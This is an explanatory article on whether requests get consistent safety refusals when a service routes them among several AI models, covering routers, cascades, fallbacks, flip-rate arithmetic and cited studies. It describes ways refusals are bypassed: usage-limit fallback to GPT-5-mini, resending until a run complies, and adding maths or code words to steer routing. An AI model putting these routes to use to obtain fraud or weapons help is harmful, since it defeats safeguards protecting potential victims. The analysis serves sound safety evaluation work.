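# Consistency of safety refusals in systems that route requests among AI models

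## What model routing is and what consistent refusal means

Model routing means dividing requests to an AI service among several language models instead of sending them all to one. The models differ in price, speed and ability, and services route mostly to save money. For example, a small model can reformat a list, while a hard math problem may need the largest model available. Users often see a single product name, but the model that answers may depend on how hard the question looks, how busy the servers are, or how many messages the user has already sent that day.

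Developers train models to refuse certain requests, e.g. for help with fraud or weapons, but the exact limits vary by model. A service that routes among several models may therefore refuse a request on one path and answer it on another. Refusal consistency is the degree to which the same request gets the same decision whichever path it takes through the service.

Suppose a person asks a chat service for a letter that would trick a pensioner out of her savings. In the morning, the service sends the request to its large model, which refuses. The person makes the same request that evening, after using up the day's allowance for the large model, so the service sends it to a smaller model. The smaller model writes the letter, even though the company's rules on fraud have not changed.

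It is easy to find pairs of models in which one refuses a request and the other answers it. Al Hasan and Biswas (2026), in *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, gave two small, downloadable models a question from a public test set that asked why pregnant women should have their partners make decisions for them. Llama-3-8B refused, and DeepSeek-R1-7B produced an organised list of benefits. Those two models were not part of one service, but NBC News' *ChatGPT safety systems can be bypassed to get weapons instructions* (2025) reports on two that were both used in ChatGPT. Given a prompt written to bypass the safeguards, GPT-5 refused in all 20 tests, while GPT-5-mini, which took over once a user reached a usage limit, complied in 49% of its tests. Twenty tests is a small sample, but a model that complied half the time would refuse in all 20 independent tests only about once in a million tries,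 so chance does not explain the gap.

### Routers and cascades

A router reads a request and picks one model to answer it before any model has answered. A cascade runs models in order, usually cheapest first, and stops when an answer passes a quality check. Each step from one model to the next is an escalation, and the models available to a router or cascade are its model pool. The survey *Dynamic Model Routing and Cascading for Efficient LLM Inference* (Moslem and Kelleher, 2026) draws the same distinction between routers and cascades and adds that production systems often combine the two.

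```
ROUTER    request -> router picks a model -> that model answers -> user

CASCADE   request -> cheapest model answers -> checker scores the answer
                        good enough      -> user
                        not good enough  -> next model answers -> checker ...
```

A router can pick any model in the pool but, as *RLCascadeRouter* (2026) points out, it cannot revise the choice after seeing the answer. A conventional cascade can reconsider an answer but has to use the models in a fixed order.

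Besides controlling spending, the checker can make a cascade more accurate than either of its models alone. *Smart Model Routing for Order-of-Magnitude LLM Cost Reduction* (2026) illustrates this with two models that each answer half of all questions correctly. A blind choice between them is right half the time. A cascade whose checker always recognises a wrong answer keeps the first model's correct half and sends the rest to the second model. If the second model gets half of those right, the total is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75. No real checker is perfect, and an escalated request takes two model calls instead of one, so a cascade can end up more expensive than going straight to the larger model. The checker also affects which refusals reach the user. The user sees only the first model's responses that the checker accepts, not a plain sample of that model's behaviour, and whether a refusal counts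 as good enough depends on the checker's design.

### What chooses the model

The signals that can change the model fall into two kinds, and most of the trouble with refusals comes from the difference between them.

Routing signals unrelated to harm include the request's difficulty, each model's price, server load, the user's remaining allowance and outages. Moslem and Kelleher list crude estimates of difficulty, such as text length or word rarity, and classifiers that learn from past results which model is likely to do well. The router that OpenAI described for GPT-5 in 2025 used conversation type, complexity, the need for tools and explicit intent (an instruction such as "think hard", not the purpose behind the question).

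A typical rule of this kind appears in Xue, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *MultiTurnRoute*. At each turn of a conversation, their router picks the model with the highest value of

(1 − λ) × predicted quality − λ × predicted cost,

where λ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much the operator cares about money. The rule has no term for harm. It can also move a conversation from one model to another partway through, for reasons the user could not guess. A model that has already processed the earlier turns can reuse that work, and at the prices Xue and colleagues cite for one Claude model, reused input costs a tenth of fresh input. A model with a higher list price may then be the cheaper choice for the next turn. The same harmful request can therefore reach one model as the opening message of a chat and another as its twentieth, because of what happens to sit in a cache.

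In a fallback, a second model answers a request after the first was blocked, failed or reached a limit. Zuplo's *Fallback Model*, a documentation page for software that passes an application's requests to model providers, describes two fallback settings. One specifies a model to try after a provider error or a timeout, which is 60 seconds by default. The other specifies a model to use when the software would otherwise reject the request because of a usage limit.

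Signals about harm come from a safety classifier, a separate model or probe that flags harmful requests or outputs. A flag may stop the request or change which model answers it. *False Floors* (Bhatti and Vaddina, 2026) describes routers that classify each request and block or steer the flagged ones before they reach any model. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 passes flagged requests to the less capable Claude Opus 4.8, according to Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*.

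A signal "unrelated to harm" measures something other than harm, but it may still correlate with harm. If harmful requests tend to be short and plainly worded, a router that treats short, plain requests as easy will unintentionally send a larger share of harmful requests to the weaker (less capable) model, which may be better or worse at refusing than the other model.

### Refusal, over-refusal and harmful compliance

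A refusal is a response that declines all of a request or the harmful part of it. The model may write the refusal, or a safety classifier in front of the model may block the request before the model responds. In *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, Jordan (2026) sent 7,664 test prompts to each of six commercial models and logged the providers' classifier blocks separately from refusals in the replies. The distinction matters under routing because a different path can change the model, the classifier, or both.

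Al Hasan and Biswas classify every response as a refusal, safe compliance (a helpful answer that does no harm) or unsafe compliance.

- Over-refusal rate = P(refusal | harmless request), the share of harmless requests that the model refuses.
- Harmful compliance rate = P(unsafe compliance | harmful request), the share of harmful requests that get a harmful answer. Papers on attacks call it the attack success rate.

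The harmful compliance rate is the share of harmful requests that get a harmful answer, which can be smaller than the share that get any answer. Suppose a model receives 100 harmful requests. It refuses 60, gives 25 a harmless answer (for example, by explaining why the premise of a bigoted question is false) and gives 15 a harmful one. It answered 40 requests, but its harmful compliance rate is 15%. A study that records only "refused" or "answered" will therefore count some changes between refusing and answering where the answer was harmless.

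The two rates were almost uncorrelated (−0.032) across the 21 models that Al Hasan and Biswas tested. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduces a public index of model safety that scores refusals of harmful requests together with answers to harmless ones, because a model that refused everything would otherwise rank first. The index covers only harms that nearly everyone condemns and omits subjects, such as bias, where the right response is a matter of judgement. Consistency calls for the same caution, because when two models respond differently to a borderline request, both decisions may be defensible.

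### Three meanings of consistency

People who ask for consistent refusals may want the same refusal rate, the same decisions or the same policy, and a service can meet one of these demands but not another.

Equal rates means that every path refuses the same share of requests. This is the easiest property to check, but it guarantees very little. For example, two models that each refuse five of the same ten harmful requests have equal rates, even if they refuse different ones.

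| Harmful request | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stronger model | refuse | refuse | refuse | refuse | refuse | answer | answer | answer | answer | answer |
| Weaker model | answer | answer | answer | answer | refuse | refuse | refuse | refuse | refuse | answer |

Both models refuse 50% of the requests, but they make the same decision on only two of the ten, numbers 5 and 10. The flip rate, the share of requests whose decision changes between the two models, is therefore 80%. An auditor who compared only the averages would see no difference. A user who could reach both models, by waiting for a limit to take effect or by opening a new chat, would get answers to nine of the ten requests, while either model alone would answer five.

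Two models can have the same average refusal rate and still disagree on many requests. If one model refuses a share p of the requests and the other a share q, the flip rate is at least the difference between p and q, and at most the smaller of p + q and 2 − p − q. When both models refuse 50% of requests, the flip rate can be anywhere from zero to 100%, but when both refuse 99%, it cannot exceed 2%. Average refusal rates are therefore informative about consistency when both models refuse nearly everything harmful, and close to useless when the rates are in the middle of the range.

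The pattern in the table is invented, but researchers have measured the same effect in automated content moderation. In *Algorithmic Arbitrariness in Content Moderation*, Gomez, Machado and colleagues (2024) trained classifiers to detect toxic text, varying only the random seed used in training. The classifiers had similar average accuracy, yet the decision could change with the seed for about 30% of the texts, including some that human annotators had judged unanimously. The 30% figure does not transfer to refusals, because these classifiers label text rather than decide whether to reply, but chat models with similar averages can also differ in their individual decisions.

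In the strict sense, refusal consistency means equal decisions, with each request treated the same way on every path. The flip rate measures how far a service falls short of this. No service should expect a flip rate of zero, because even a single model can make different decisions on the same request. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) examined 70,080 responses from four models under different random seeds and temperatures (temperature controls how much chance affects the choice of words) and found decisions that changed between runs. Such changes also appeared among responses that two independent judge models had labelled alike, so labelling noise alone does not explain them. Flips between two paths therefore count against the routing only when they exceed the number a single model would have produced anyway.

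Consistency in this sense is also not the same as safety. A pool whose models answer every harmful request is perfectly consistent.

Equal policy means that one set of rules governs every path, while safeguards increase with the model's capability. A rule against giving real help to attackers could require a strong model to refuse a request but allow a weak model to answer it, because the weak model's attempt at a computer attack may be worthless while the strong model's may work. Developers reason this way. OpenAI added biological and chemical safeguards to the more capable thinking model in GPT-5 as a precaution, and Understanding AI attributes the strict filters on Fable 5 to the hacking ability it shares with Claude Mythos, a model Anthropic had decided against releasing to the general public.

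This is a reasonable position, but it can excuse too much. Scaled safeguards explain why a stronger model refuses what a weaker one answers, but never the reverse. Even then, they justify the gap only if the weaker model's answers are too poor to help anybody, which someone has to check by reading them. NBC News found that GPT-5 refused more often than GPT-5-mini, as scaled safeguards would predict, but refusal counts alone cannot show whether GPT-5-mini's answers were too poor to help.

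### Costs in both directions

Inconsistent refusals cause harm whether a request reaches a permissive model or a strict one. When a permissive model answers, the service gives out content it has decided to withhold. Users can resend a refused request in the hope of reaching that model, so the number of refusals by the strictest model overstates how much protection they provide.

On the strict path, people with ordinary purposes can be refused answers that the service allows. *RefusalBench* (2026) gave identical biology prompts to a panel of models and recorded refusal rates from 0.6% to 94.9%. Three models refused more than half of the prompts that were deliberately written as legitimate research requests. If a router moved a biologist's questions between models that differ this much, whether she got help would depend on which model the router chose. When a reporter for Understanding AI asked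 Fable 5 "What is protein?", the service moved him to another model, although Fable 5 answered the same question normally soon afterwards.

One remedy is to stop routing and send every request to the best fixed model, the one in the pool that would do least harm if it answered everything. This removes the differences between paths, but that model may also refuse many harmless requests. In the pool of 44 models that Bhatti and Vaddina examined, the model with the lowest harm refused harmless requests at 1.62 times the median rate.

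## How routers learn to judge difficulty

A router has to choose a model before any model answers, so it relies on a prediction. Many trained routers are difficulty classifiers, which predict from a request whether the weaker model's answer will be good enough. *Hybrid LLM* (Ding, Mallick and colleagues, 2024) calls a request easy when the smaller model's response is close in quality to the larger model's, even if the request is hard to answer. A question that neither model can answer well can therefore count as easy, and by the same logic so can a request that both models refuse.

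### From past requests to a threshold

To train a difficulty classifier, a developer collects requests and gets an answer to each one from both models. The developer labels each pair of answers with either the winner or whether the weaker model's answer was good enough, and trains a predictor to estimate that label from the request alone. The developer then picks a threshold that fits the budget. Once the service is running, the router computes a score for each new request and compares it with the threshold to choose a model.

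Ong, Almahairi and colleagues (2024), in *RouteLLM*, use this rule: send request q to the stronger model if

P(stronger model wins | q) ≥ α,

and to the weaker model otherwise, where α is the threshold. Here is the rule at two thresholds, with invented scores.

| Request | Predicted chance that the stronger model wins | α = 0.3 | α = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Put a list in alphabetical order | 0.10 | weaker | weaker |
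| Suggest a week of dinners | 0.35 | stronger | weaker |
| Write a letter to trick a pensioner | 0.45 | stronger | weaker |
| Find the bug in a program | 0.70 | stronger | stronger |
| Prove a theorem | 0.90 | stronger | stronger |

Ong and colleagues put the average price of GPT-4, their stronger model, at $24.70 per million tokens (a token is a word or part of one) and that of Mixtral 8x7B, their weaker model, at $0.24. If the five requests are equally long, a threshold of 0.3 gives an average price of $19.81 per million tokens and a threshold of 0.6 gives $10.02. Raising the threshold from 0.3 to 0.6 therefore roughly halves the operator's bill without any retraining. It also moves the request for the fraud letter to the weaker model, so whether the letter gets written now depends on how that model handles fraud requests.

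The threshold follows from the trade-off between quality and cost. Under the objective that Xue and colleagues use, (1 − λ) × quality − λ × cost, the stronger model is the better choice when

predicted gain in quality > λ / (1 − λ) × extra cost.

Suppose the win probability measures the gain, and the stronger model costs 0.3 more on a scale from 0 to 1. With λ = 1/2, quality and cost count equally and the threshold is 0.3. With λ = 2/3, cost counts twice as much as quality and the threshold is 0.6.

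An operator can also set α from a budget, without choosing λ. If the budget covers sending 40% of traffic to the stronger model, the operator scores a sample of past requests and sets α so that 40% of them score at or above it. The share stays near 40% only while new traffic resembles the sample. If programming questions surge before university exams, more requests will reach the threshold and spending will rise. An operator who then raises α to get back on budget will move borderline requests of every other kind to the weaker model, including harmful ones.

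### Votes, graders and reference answers

Ong and colleagues used about 80,000 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a website where people put a question to two unnamed models and vote for the better reply or a tie. Each pair of models appeared in fewer than 0.1% of the comparisons, too few to train on. The researchers therefore sorted the 64 models into ten tiers by leaderboard rank and treated the top two tiers as "stronger" and the third as "weaker". For training, they kept each request and the identity of the winner and discarded the replies.

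They added about 120,000 comparisons between GPT-4 and Mixtral 8x7B, judged by GPT-4 itself, for a total of around $700. A third source was about 1,500 multiple-choice exam questions with known answers.

From these labels they built four types of router:

- Similarity-weighted ranking looks up past requests that resemble the new one and gives their votes more weight. It needs no training in advance.
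- Matrix factorisation, a method borrowed from recommendation systems, represents every model and every request as a list of numbers and learns which combinations go well together.
- A BERT classifier is a small text-reading network with an output for the win probability.
- The largest router is a version of the language model Llama 3 8B that gives the win probability as its reply.

The researchers compared the routers by the share of requests each had to send to GPT-4 to close half the quality gap between the two models. On MT Bench, a set of 160 open-ended questions, random routing needed about 49%. Matrix factorisation needed 25% after training on votes alone and 13% once the training data included GPT-4's judgements. On the exam questions of the MMLU benchmark, routers trained only on votes did about as well as random routing. Adding the 1,500 exam questions, less than 2% of the training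 data, lowered the requirement from about 50% to 35% for three of the four routers. Labels for one kind of request apparently do little to help a router judge another kind. A router whose training data contained few harmful requests has therefore had little chance to learn anything reliable about them.

Ding and colleagues used no votes. They scored every response with BARTScore, an automatic measure of text quality, and defined the quality gap of a request x as

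H(x) = quality of the smaller model's response − quality of the larger model's response.

In their simplest version, the label is 1 if H(x) is zero or more. The router sends requests with a high score to the smaller model, the reverse of RouteLLM's convention. Because a model's answers to the same request can vary in quality, a second version draws ten responses from each model and uses as its label the share of comparisons in which the smaller model does at least as well. This fails if one model is far better. When Ding and colleagues paired an 800-million-parameter model with one of 13 billion, the share was zero for almost 90% of requests, which left the router almost nothing to learn from. Their third version adds t points to the smaller model's score before the comparison, so that a slightly worse response still counts as good enough.

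The third version of the router could send 40% of requests to the smaller model with no measurable loss of quality when the two models were close in ability (Llama-2 7b and 13b). The loss was 2.9% for Llama-2 13b and GPT-3.5-turbo, and 10.3% for the badly matched pair.

Some labels depend on a reference answer. *Optimal Model Activation Policies for Inference Networks of Large Language Models* (2026) rebuilt two early methods using such labels. For Hybrid LLM, the label was 1 if the smaller model's answer was closer to the reference than the other model's. For FrugalGPT, a cascade, the label was 1 if the smaller model's answer matched the reference, regardless of the other model's answer.

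*Evaluating Escalation Signals for LLM Routing* (Pishehvar, Morandi and Viswanathan, 2026) explains that the definition of "should go to the larger model" has large effects. One definition is that the small model is wrong and the large one is right. Another is only that the small model is wrong. The two agree on easy and moderately hard questions but differ on the hardest ones, which both models get wrong, so sending them to the large model gains nothing. Under the first definition, the need for the large model therefore rises with difficulty and then falls. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, ranking questions by raw difficulty predicted this need with a score of 0.522, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

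### What routers of 2025 and 2026 do differently

Early routers chose between two models using only the text of the request. *RouterWise* (2026) uses a router that predicts a quality score for each model in the pool, which makes larger pools practical. *Optimizing Reasoning Efficiency through Prompt Difficulty Prediction* (2025) tried both a threshold on predicted difficulty and a rule that picks the smallest model likely to answer correctly.

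That work also reads a model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while processing a request, instead of relying on an outside text classifier. Wu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Fair and Comprehensive Evaluation of Routers in Collaborative LLM Systems*, do the same with activations from all layers of the small model, on the theory that these reveal uncertainty before the model has written anything. They train their router to predict whether the small model will answer correctly. On the 0.5-to-1 scale just described, it scored 0.69 on the kinds of question it had trained on and 0.65 on others, against 0.59 and 0.55 for the best alternative they tested. A score of 0.65 means that, given one question the small model can answer and one it cannot, the router ranks them correctly about two times in three, so which model gets a borderline request still depends a good deal on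 luck.

Other routers do more than pick one model. Moslem and Kelleher describe BEST-Route, which chooses a model and how many attempts it gets, then returns the attempt that a separate reward model rates highest. The router in *Router-R1* (2025) is itself a language model that reasons about the request, consults other models over several rounds and combines their responses. Its training uses reinforcement learning with a reward that takes cost into account.

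Difficulty is harder to judge in conversations, because a short follow-up means little without the earlier messages. Xue and colleagues give the example of a person who discusses COVID symptoms and then asks "what should I eat?" A router that reads only the last message would treat this as an ordinary question about food. But reading the whole conversation can make a router overestimate difficulty, for example when a long block of code from an earlier turn outweighs a simple new question. Their router uses a summary of the whole conversation along with the most recent turns, and learns how much weight to give this history for each new message. Training it required quality ratings for five models at every turn. It reached the strongest model's quality at up to 20.3% lower cost than the best competing router.

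The same problem arises in conversations about something harmful. "Now make it sound more official" looks like a trivial editing task unless the router's input shows that "it" is a scam letter to a pensioner.

Newer routers are not reliably better. Several sophisticated routers do not consistently beat simple baselines on the benchmark LLMRouterBench, according to *Who Pays for Efficient Inference?* (2026). *LLMRank* (2025) reports that many routers end up sending most requests to whichever single model performs best at a given cost. This would make refusals more consistent, since the same model would decide whether to refuse most requests.

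### ChatGPT's router

The router that OpenAI launched in ChatGPT in August 2025 chose between a fast model and a reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before it replies. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) lists three live signals used to train the router: when users switch models, how often they prefer a response, and measured correctness. Training continued after launch, so the same request could go to a different model from one month to the next even if neither model had changed.

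When a person reached a usage limit, the service switched to a mini version of either model. The limit triggered this switch, not a judgement of difficulty, so better router training could not have prevented it.

The automatic router lasted four months for most people. On 11 December 2025, OpenAI announced that it was "removing automatic model switching for reasoning in ChatGPT" for free users and subscribers to Go, a low-priced plan, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Defaults Free Users to Cheapest Model to Cut Back on Costs*. These users now got GPT-5.2 Instant, a fast and cheap model, unless they selected a reasoning model. *OpenAI Rolls Back Model Router for Free ChatGPT Users* (2025), a brief news summary, adds that the router had raised free users' use of reasoning models from under 1% to 7%, but had hurt daily active user numbers because people preferred speed to better answers. This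 is compatible with Gizmodo's emphasis on cost, since reasoning models are both slower and more expensive.

Plus and Pro subscribers kept automatic switching. TechRadar's *ChatGPT facilite enfin le choix du bon modèle*, written in 2026 before GPT-5.5 Instant came out, describes a menu with Instant and Thinking options for Plus, Pro and Business subscribers. By default, a setting let ChatGPT choose based on the complexity of the question. Nothing changed for the Free and Go plans. TechRadar's *ChatGPT n’utilise pas une seule IA* notes that subscribers could turn the setting off, that they might not know which model had answered, and that usage limits could still cause a switch.

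GPT-5.5 Instant became ChatGPT's default model on 5 May 2026, according to Android Authority's *ChatGPT's default model is now more direct* (2026). Exame's *Quais são os modelos do ChatGPT?* (July 2026), based on OpenAI's help pages, describes this default as a system that sends each question to the most suitable version within the Instant family. Automatic routing had therefore survived in a narrower form, even for free users. The choice between Instant, Thinking and Pro also remained, despite OpenAI's 2025 plan to merge everything into a single model. Exame also mentions a preview of GPT-5.6, which was not yet in ChatGPT, so the details may have changed again by late 2026.

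For free users, the December 2025 rollback removed one way the wording of a harmful request could change which model answered. It left usage limits in place, which caused the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini that NBC News reported.

### What routers respond to in practice

A router that has learned to recognise difficulty should send simple requests to the weaker model. Kassem, Schölkopf and Jin (2025) tested this in *How Robust Are Router-LLMs?* with requests that the weaker model could answer as well as the stronger one. These requests included 50 beginner programming exercises (e.g. sorting or adding up numbers), 540 easy-level problems from the practice site LeetCode, and 50 single-operation arithmetic problems. They tested three of the RouteLLM routers at their default threshold, mostly with GPT-4o as the stronger model, and two commercial routers from Amazon Bedrock, each of which chose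 between models from one developer.

| Share sent to the stronger model | Simple code | Easy LeetCode | Simple maths | Translation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matrix factorisation | 100% | 99.8% | 100% | 100% |
| BERT classifier | 100% | 100% | 98% | 93.8% |
| Llama-based router | 92% | 100% | 100% | 97.9% |
| Amazon Bedrock, Meta models | 32% | 24% | 70% | 65.3% |
| Amazon Bedrock, Anthropic models | 30% | 7% | 64% | 79.5% |

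The three open routers sent almost all of this work to the stronger model, though none of it needed to go there. However, matrix factorisation sent only 20% of the MT Bench writing prompts to the stronger model, and simple factual questions also went mostly to the weaker one. The routers seem to have learned that code and maths are hard and writing is easy, which is true on average but often false for a particular request. The commercial routers did better on code but still sent about two thirds of the simple maths to the stronger model.

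Kassem and colleagues took requests about writing, science and role play that the router had been sending to the weaker model, and added words from maths or programming. On average, this changed the router's choice of model for 98% of the requests.

The threshold may explain part of the result for simple tasks. The routers had learned from comparisons involving older models, and a default that suited those models may be too low for the pairs in this test. But raising the threshold did not separate hard maths from easy maths very well. As it rose from 0.6 to 0.8, the share of MT Bench maths questions sent to the stronger model fell from 100% to zero, and requests in other categories, such as role play, also moved to the weaker model. The narrow range of the maths scores suggests that the router responds more to whether a question is about maths than to how hard it is.

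Pishehvar and colleagues found a related problem with a method that draws several answers from the small model and measures how much they disagree in meaning. The method seemed to work very well on a set of artificial arithmetic problems, but a rule based on the number of digits and operations did equally well without calling any model. On GSM8K, the method did provide real information about the small model's mistakes, with a score of 0.871. Without a comparison to a simple rule, a test can't show whether a method detects the model's mistakes or only picks up surface features of the problems.

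If a router chooses a model based on a request's subject and vocabulary, harmful requests may go to different models for reasons unrelated to their harm. For example, writing a fraud letter is a writing task, while creating malware is a programming task. Kassem and colleagues also tested harmful prompts, and all three open routers sent more of them to the weaker model.

### How refusals enter the labels

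RouteLLM's training data shows which model won each comparison but not whether either model refused, because Ong and colleagues discarded the replies. One can still infer from the method how refusals would affect such labels, but this is not a measurement.

In the fraud letter example, the stronger model declines and the weaker model writes a persuasive letter. A voter who wanted the letter picks the weaker model. The label is the same as if both models had suggested dinners and the weaker one had better ideas, so the router learns that requests like this one do not need the stronger model. A voter who was testing the models' safety might have picked the stronger model.

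| Responses to a harmful request | Winner if the judge rewards help | Winner if the judge rewards a correct refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Both refuse | tie | tie |
| Only the stronger model refuses | weaker | stronger |
| Only the weaker model refuses | stronger | weaker |

A router trained to judge difficulty can also learn an unplanned policy on harmful requests, which depends on what its judges reward. To the extent that it can recognise these requests by their wording, the router learns to send them to whichever model answers them if the judges reward help, or to whichever model refuses if they reward correct refusals. A tie between the two models' answers lowers the predicted chance that the stronger model wins, so the router favours the weaker one. This does no damage as long as the weaker model keeps refusing.

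RouteLLM's two main sources of labels may even conflict on harmful requests. Many people who type such requests into Chatbot Arena presumably want an answer, whereas GPT-4, which was itself trained to refuse them, may prefer a refusal when it acts as judge.

Rewarding help reduces over-refusal. If the weaker model refuses a harmless question, such as how to kill a process on a computer, the stronger model wins the comparison and the router learns to send such questions to it. But the label is the same when the weaker model was right to refuse and the stronger one gave a harmful answer.

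Labels based on correctness have the same problem. Suppose both models correctly refuse a request, but the grader expects an answer and marks every refusal as wrong. Under Pishehvar and colleagues' first definition, the larger model is not needed, because it fails too. Under their second, the request should go to the larger model, because the small one failed. The label therefore depends on which definition the developer chose with maths problems in mind.

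In *HyDRA* (2026), a judge model scores a cheap and a strong response from 1 to 5 on reasoning, code generation, debugging and tool use. For each of these skills, the label is

max(0, strong score − cheap score) / 5.

A refusal would probably score near the bottom on all four. If the strong model refuses a request for malware and the cheap model writes it, the difference in scores is negative, so the formula sets the label to zero and the router learns that the request does not need the strong model. If only the cheap model refuses, the label can reach its maximum of 0.8, which trains the router to send such requests to the model that complied.

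Routers that draw several attempts from one model can also make a service more permissive, even though the model itself hasn't changed. Suppose that a model refuses a certain request 80% of the time, and that the reward model always rates an answer above a refusal. With one attempt, the user gets an answer 20% of the time. With five independent attempts, the chance that at least one is an answer is 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67%. A reward model that favours correct refusals would have the opposite effect.

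The live signals in GPT-5's router could work in a similar way. A user who switches to another model after a refusal gives the router evidence that it chose badly, whether the question was harmless or dangerous. OpenAI's safety training may reduce this effect because it trains the GPT-5 models to give as much safe help as they can instead of refusing outright. A partial answer is less likely than a refusal to lose a vote or lead a user to switch models.

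Even where refusals did shape the votes, a router may have learned the refusal patterns of models other than the ones it serves. Ong and colleagues trained routers on tiers of models and then used them, without retraining, for pairs of Claude 3 and Llama 3.1 models that did not appear in the training data. The routers still saved money, because a question that is hard for one weaker model tends to be hard for another. Refusals may not carry over in this way, since a router could learn from votes on a strict top-tier model and then serve a pool in which the stronger model is the permissive one.

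Kassem and colleagues looked for the cause in the training data. For the harmful requests in their test, they retrieved the most similar requests from the RouteLLM routers' training data and checked which model those were labelled for. They report that 45 of the 48 harmful requests sent to the weaker model closely resembled training examples, and suggest that the data could act as a back door. This would fit a judge who rewards helpful answers. But in their discussion they write that the training examples close to the harmful, coding and maths requests are mostly labelled for the stronger model, which conflicts with that explanation.

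## How far refusals differ between models, serving routes and repeated runs

Routing can make refusals inconsistent only if the models in the pool respond differently to the same request. Many do, but the difference between models is easy to overstate because a single model can also refuse a request on one run and answer it on another.

### Measuring a difference

To compare two models, a tester sends both the same harmful and harmless requests and labels each response. The labels give each model's harmful compliance rate and over-refusal rate, and comparing the two models' labels request by request gives the flip rate. The tester then runs each model a second time to see how many decisions change by chance alone.

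Write F(A, B) for the share of requests on which models A and B make different decisions, and F(A, A) for the share on which two runs of A differ. The flip rate after correcting for noise is

excess flip rate = F(A, B) − [F(A, A) + F(B, B)] / 2.

To see why the average of the two models' own flip rates is the right amount to subtract, suppose A refuses a particular request with probability a and B refuses it with probability b, independently each time.

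- Chance that A and B differ: a(1 − b) + b(1 − a)
- Chance that two runs of A differ: 2a(1 − a)
- Chance that two runs of B differ: 2b(1 − b)

The subtraction leaves an excess of (a − b)², which is zero when the two models are equally likely to refuse each request, even if both models' decisions vary widely between repeated runs.

Here is an invented example with 100 harmful requests.

| Requests | Stronger model refuses | Weaker model refuses | Flips between the models | Flips, stronger model run twice | Flips, weaker model run twice |
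|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 about weapons | always | always | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 20 for fraud letters | always | never | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| 20 borderline | half the time | half the time | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| All 100 | | | 30 | 10 | 10 |

If every answer is harmful, the harmful compliance rate is 10% for the stronger model and 30% for the weaker one. The raw flip rate is 30%, but a third of those flips come from borderline requests that each model answers at random half the time. The excess flip rate is 30% − (10% + 10%)/2 = 20%, all of which comes from the fraud letters.

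The excess shows whether two paths really differ, but it understates moderate differences. If the weaker model refused the fraud letters half the time instead of never, the letters would add only 20 × (1 − 0.5)² = 5 points to the excess, although a user would still get the letter on about half of tries. The harmful compliance rates are a better measure of how much harmful content a path gives out.

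The same calculation works for harmless requests, where a flip means that only one of the models helps a person with an ordinary question. Results for harmful and harmless requests are best reported separately, because a pool of models can be consistent on weapons requests but inconsistent on biology homework.

These differences depend on what counts as a refusal. *SORRY-Bench* (Xie, Qi and colleagues, 2024) counted a response as compliant if it contained substantial content that helped with the request, even if it opened with an apology. A tester who only searches for phrases such as "I'm sorry" would label the same response a refusal. The paper's test of more than 50 models also found that agreement between models varies with the subject. Almost all the models refused most requests for harassment, but only one, Gemini 1.5 Flash, consistently refused to give legal advice. A test set with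 many requests for legal advice would therefore produce a higher flip rate from the same pool of models.

### How much a single model varies

*The Instability of Safety* provides the noise figures for four small open models. It ran 876 harmful requests from two public test sets five times each at each of four temperatures. The requests had no added tricks to get past the safeguards. The table gives the share of requests for which at least one of the five runs differed from the others.

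| Temperature | Gemma 3 12B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 3 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.9% | 5.1% | 12.0% | 9.2% |
| 1.0 | 12.6% | 23.6% | 18.4% | 22.8% |

The formula above needs the share of requests whose outcome changes between two runs, so these five-run rates can't be used in it directly. Five runs give more chances for a change. If a model refuses a request 90% of the time, two runs will differ 18% of the time, but five runs will include at least one differing result 41% of the time. A tester who subtracted the five-run rate from a two-run comparison would subtract too much and might conclude that two quite different models were consistent.

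The study sorted responses into refusals, partial answers and full answers. Across all twenty runs, an average of 24.9% of requests changed label at least once. Counting partial answers as full answers lowered this to 17.8%, and counting them as refusals lowered it to 11.4%. Changing how partial answers are counted can therefore remove more than half of the apparent instability.

Some flips come from the judge model. At temperature 0, Qwen 2.5 gave identical text in all five runs for 154 requests, yet the judge gave mixed labels to nine of them. For Llama 3.1, this happened with one request in 643. A tester can easily measure this by sending identical responses to the judge twice, and should do so for each model, since Llama's rate would have greatly underestimated Qwen's.

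Models also differ in how much their results vary between repeated runs. *Most of the LLM Routing Gap Is Task Type* (2026), which covers routing in general rather than refusals, compared two runs of each of 14 models on 294 items. The outcome changed between runs in 221 of the 4,116 cases, or 5.37%. Gemini 3.7 Flash had no changes and DeepSeek V4 Flash had 32, about 11% of its items, so a single figure for the whole pool would have misstated the variation in both.

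Changes between runs were concentrated in a few subjects. *The Instability of Safety* called a request unstable if fewer than 16 of its 20 responses had the same label. 89% of the requests about copyrighted text were unstable, but none of the 15 about self-harm were.

Because of this noise, someone who wants the fraud letter may be able to get it by asking the same model again, without waiting for the service to change models. Among the requests that a model answered at least once in twenty runs, the median number of tries to get an answer was two.

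The four models in this study have between 7 and 12 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. Large commercial models may refuse more consistently than these or less so.

### The audit of 21 models

Al Hasan and Biswas made a much broader comparison, with 21 open models and over 7.1 million responses, all at temperature 0. They used four public test sets:

- OR-Bench tests how models handle harmless requests that look dangerous, and includes harmful ones for comparison.
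- XSTest pairs safe and unsafe questions with similar structures.
- ToxiGen contains hateful and harmless text about demographic groups.
- BOLD contains mostly harmless prompts about people and groups, drawn from Wikipedia.

Two of the audited models, Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen2.5-32B, also judged every response. The main results use the labels from Llama-3.3-70B.

| Model, on OR-Bench | Over-refusal rate | Harmful compliance rate |
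|---|---|---|
| Airavata-7B | 40.70% | 11.70% |
| Llama-3-8B | 11.12% | 0.30% |
| Falcon3-7B | 9.47% | 0.00% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.80% | 0.16% |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 0.26% | 29.71% |

Al Hasan and Biswas report over-refusal rates from 0.26% to 40.70%, but their full table of 22 models includes some lower rates, down to 0.04% for Mistral-7B.

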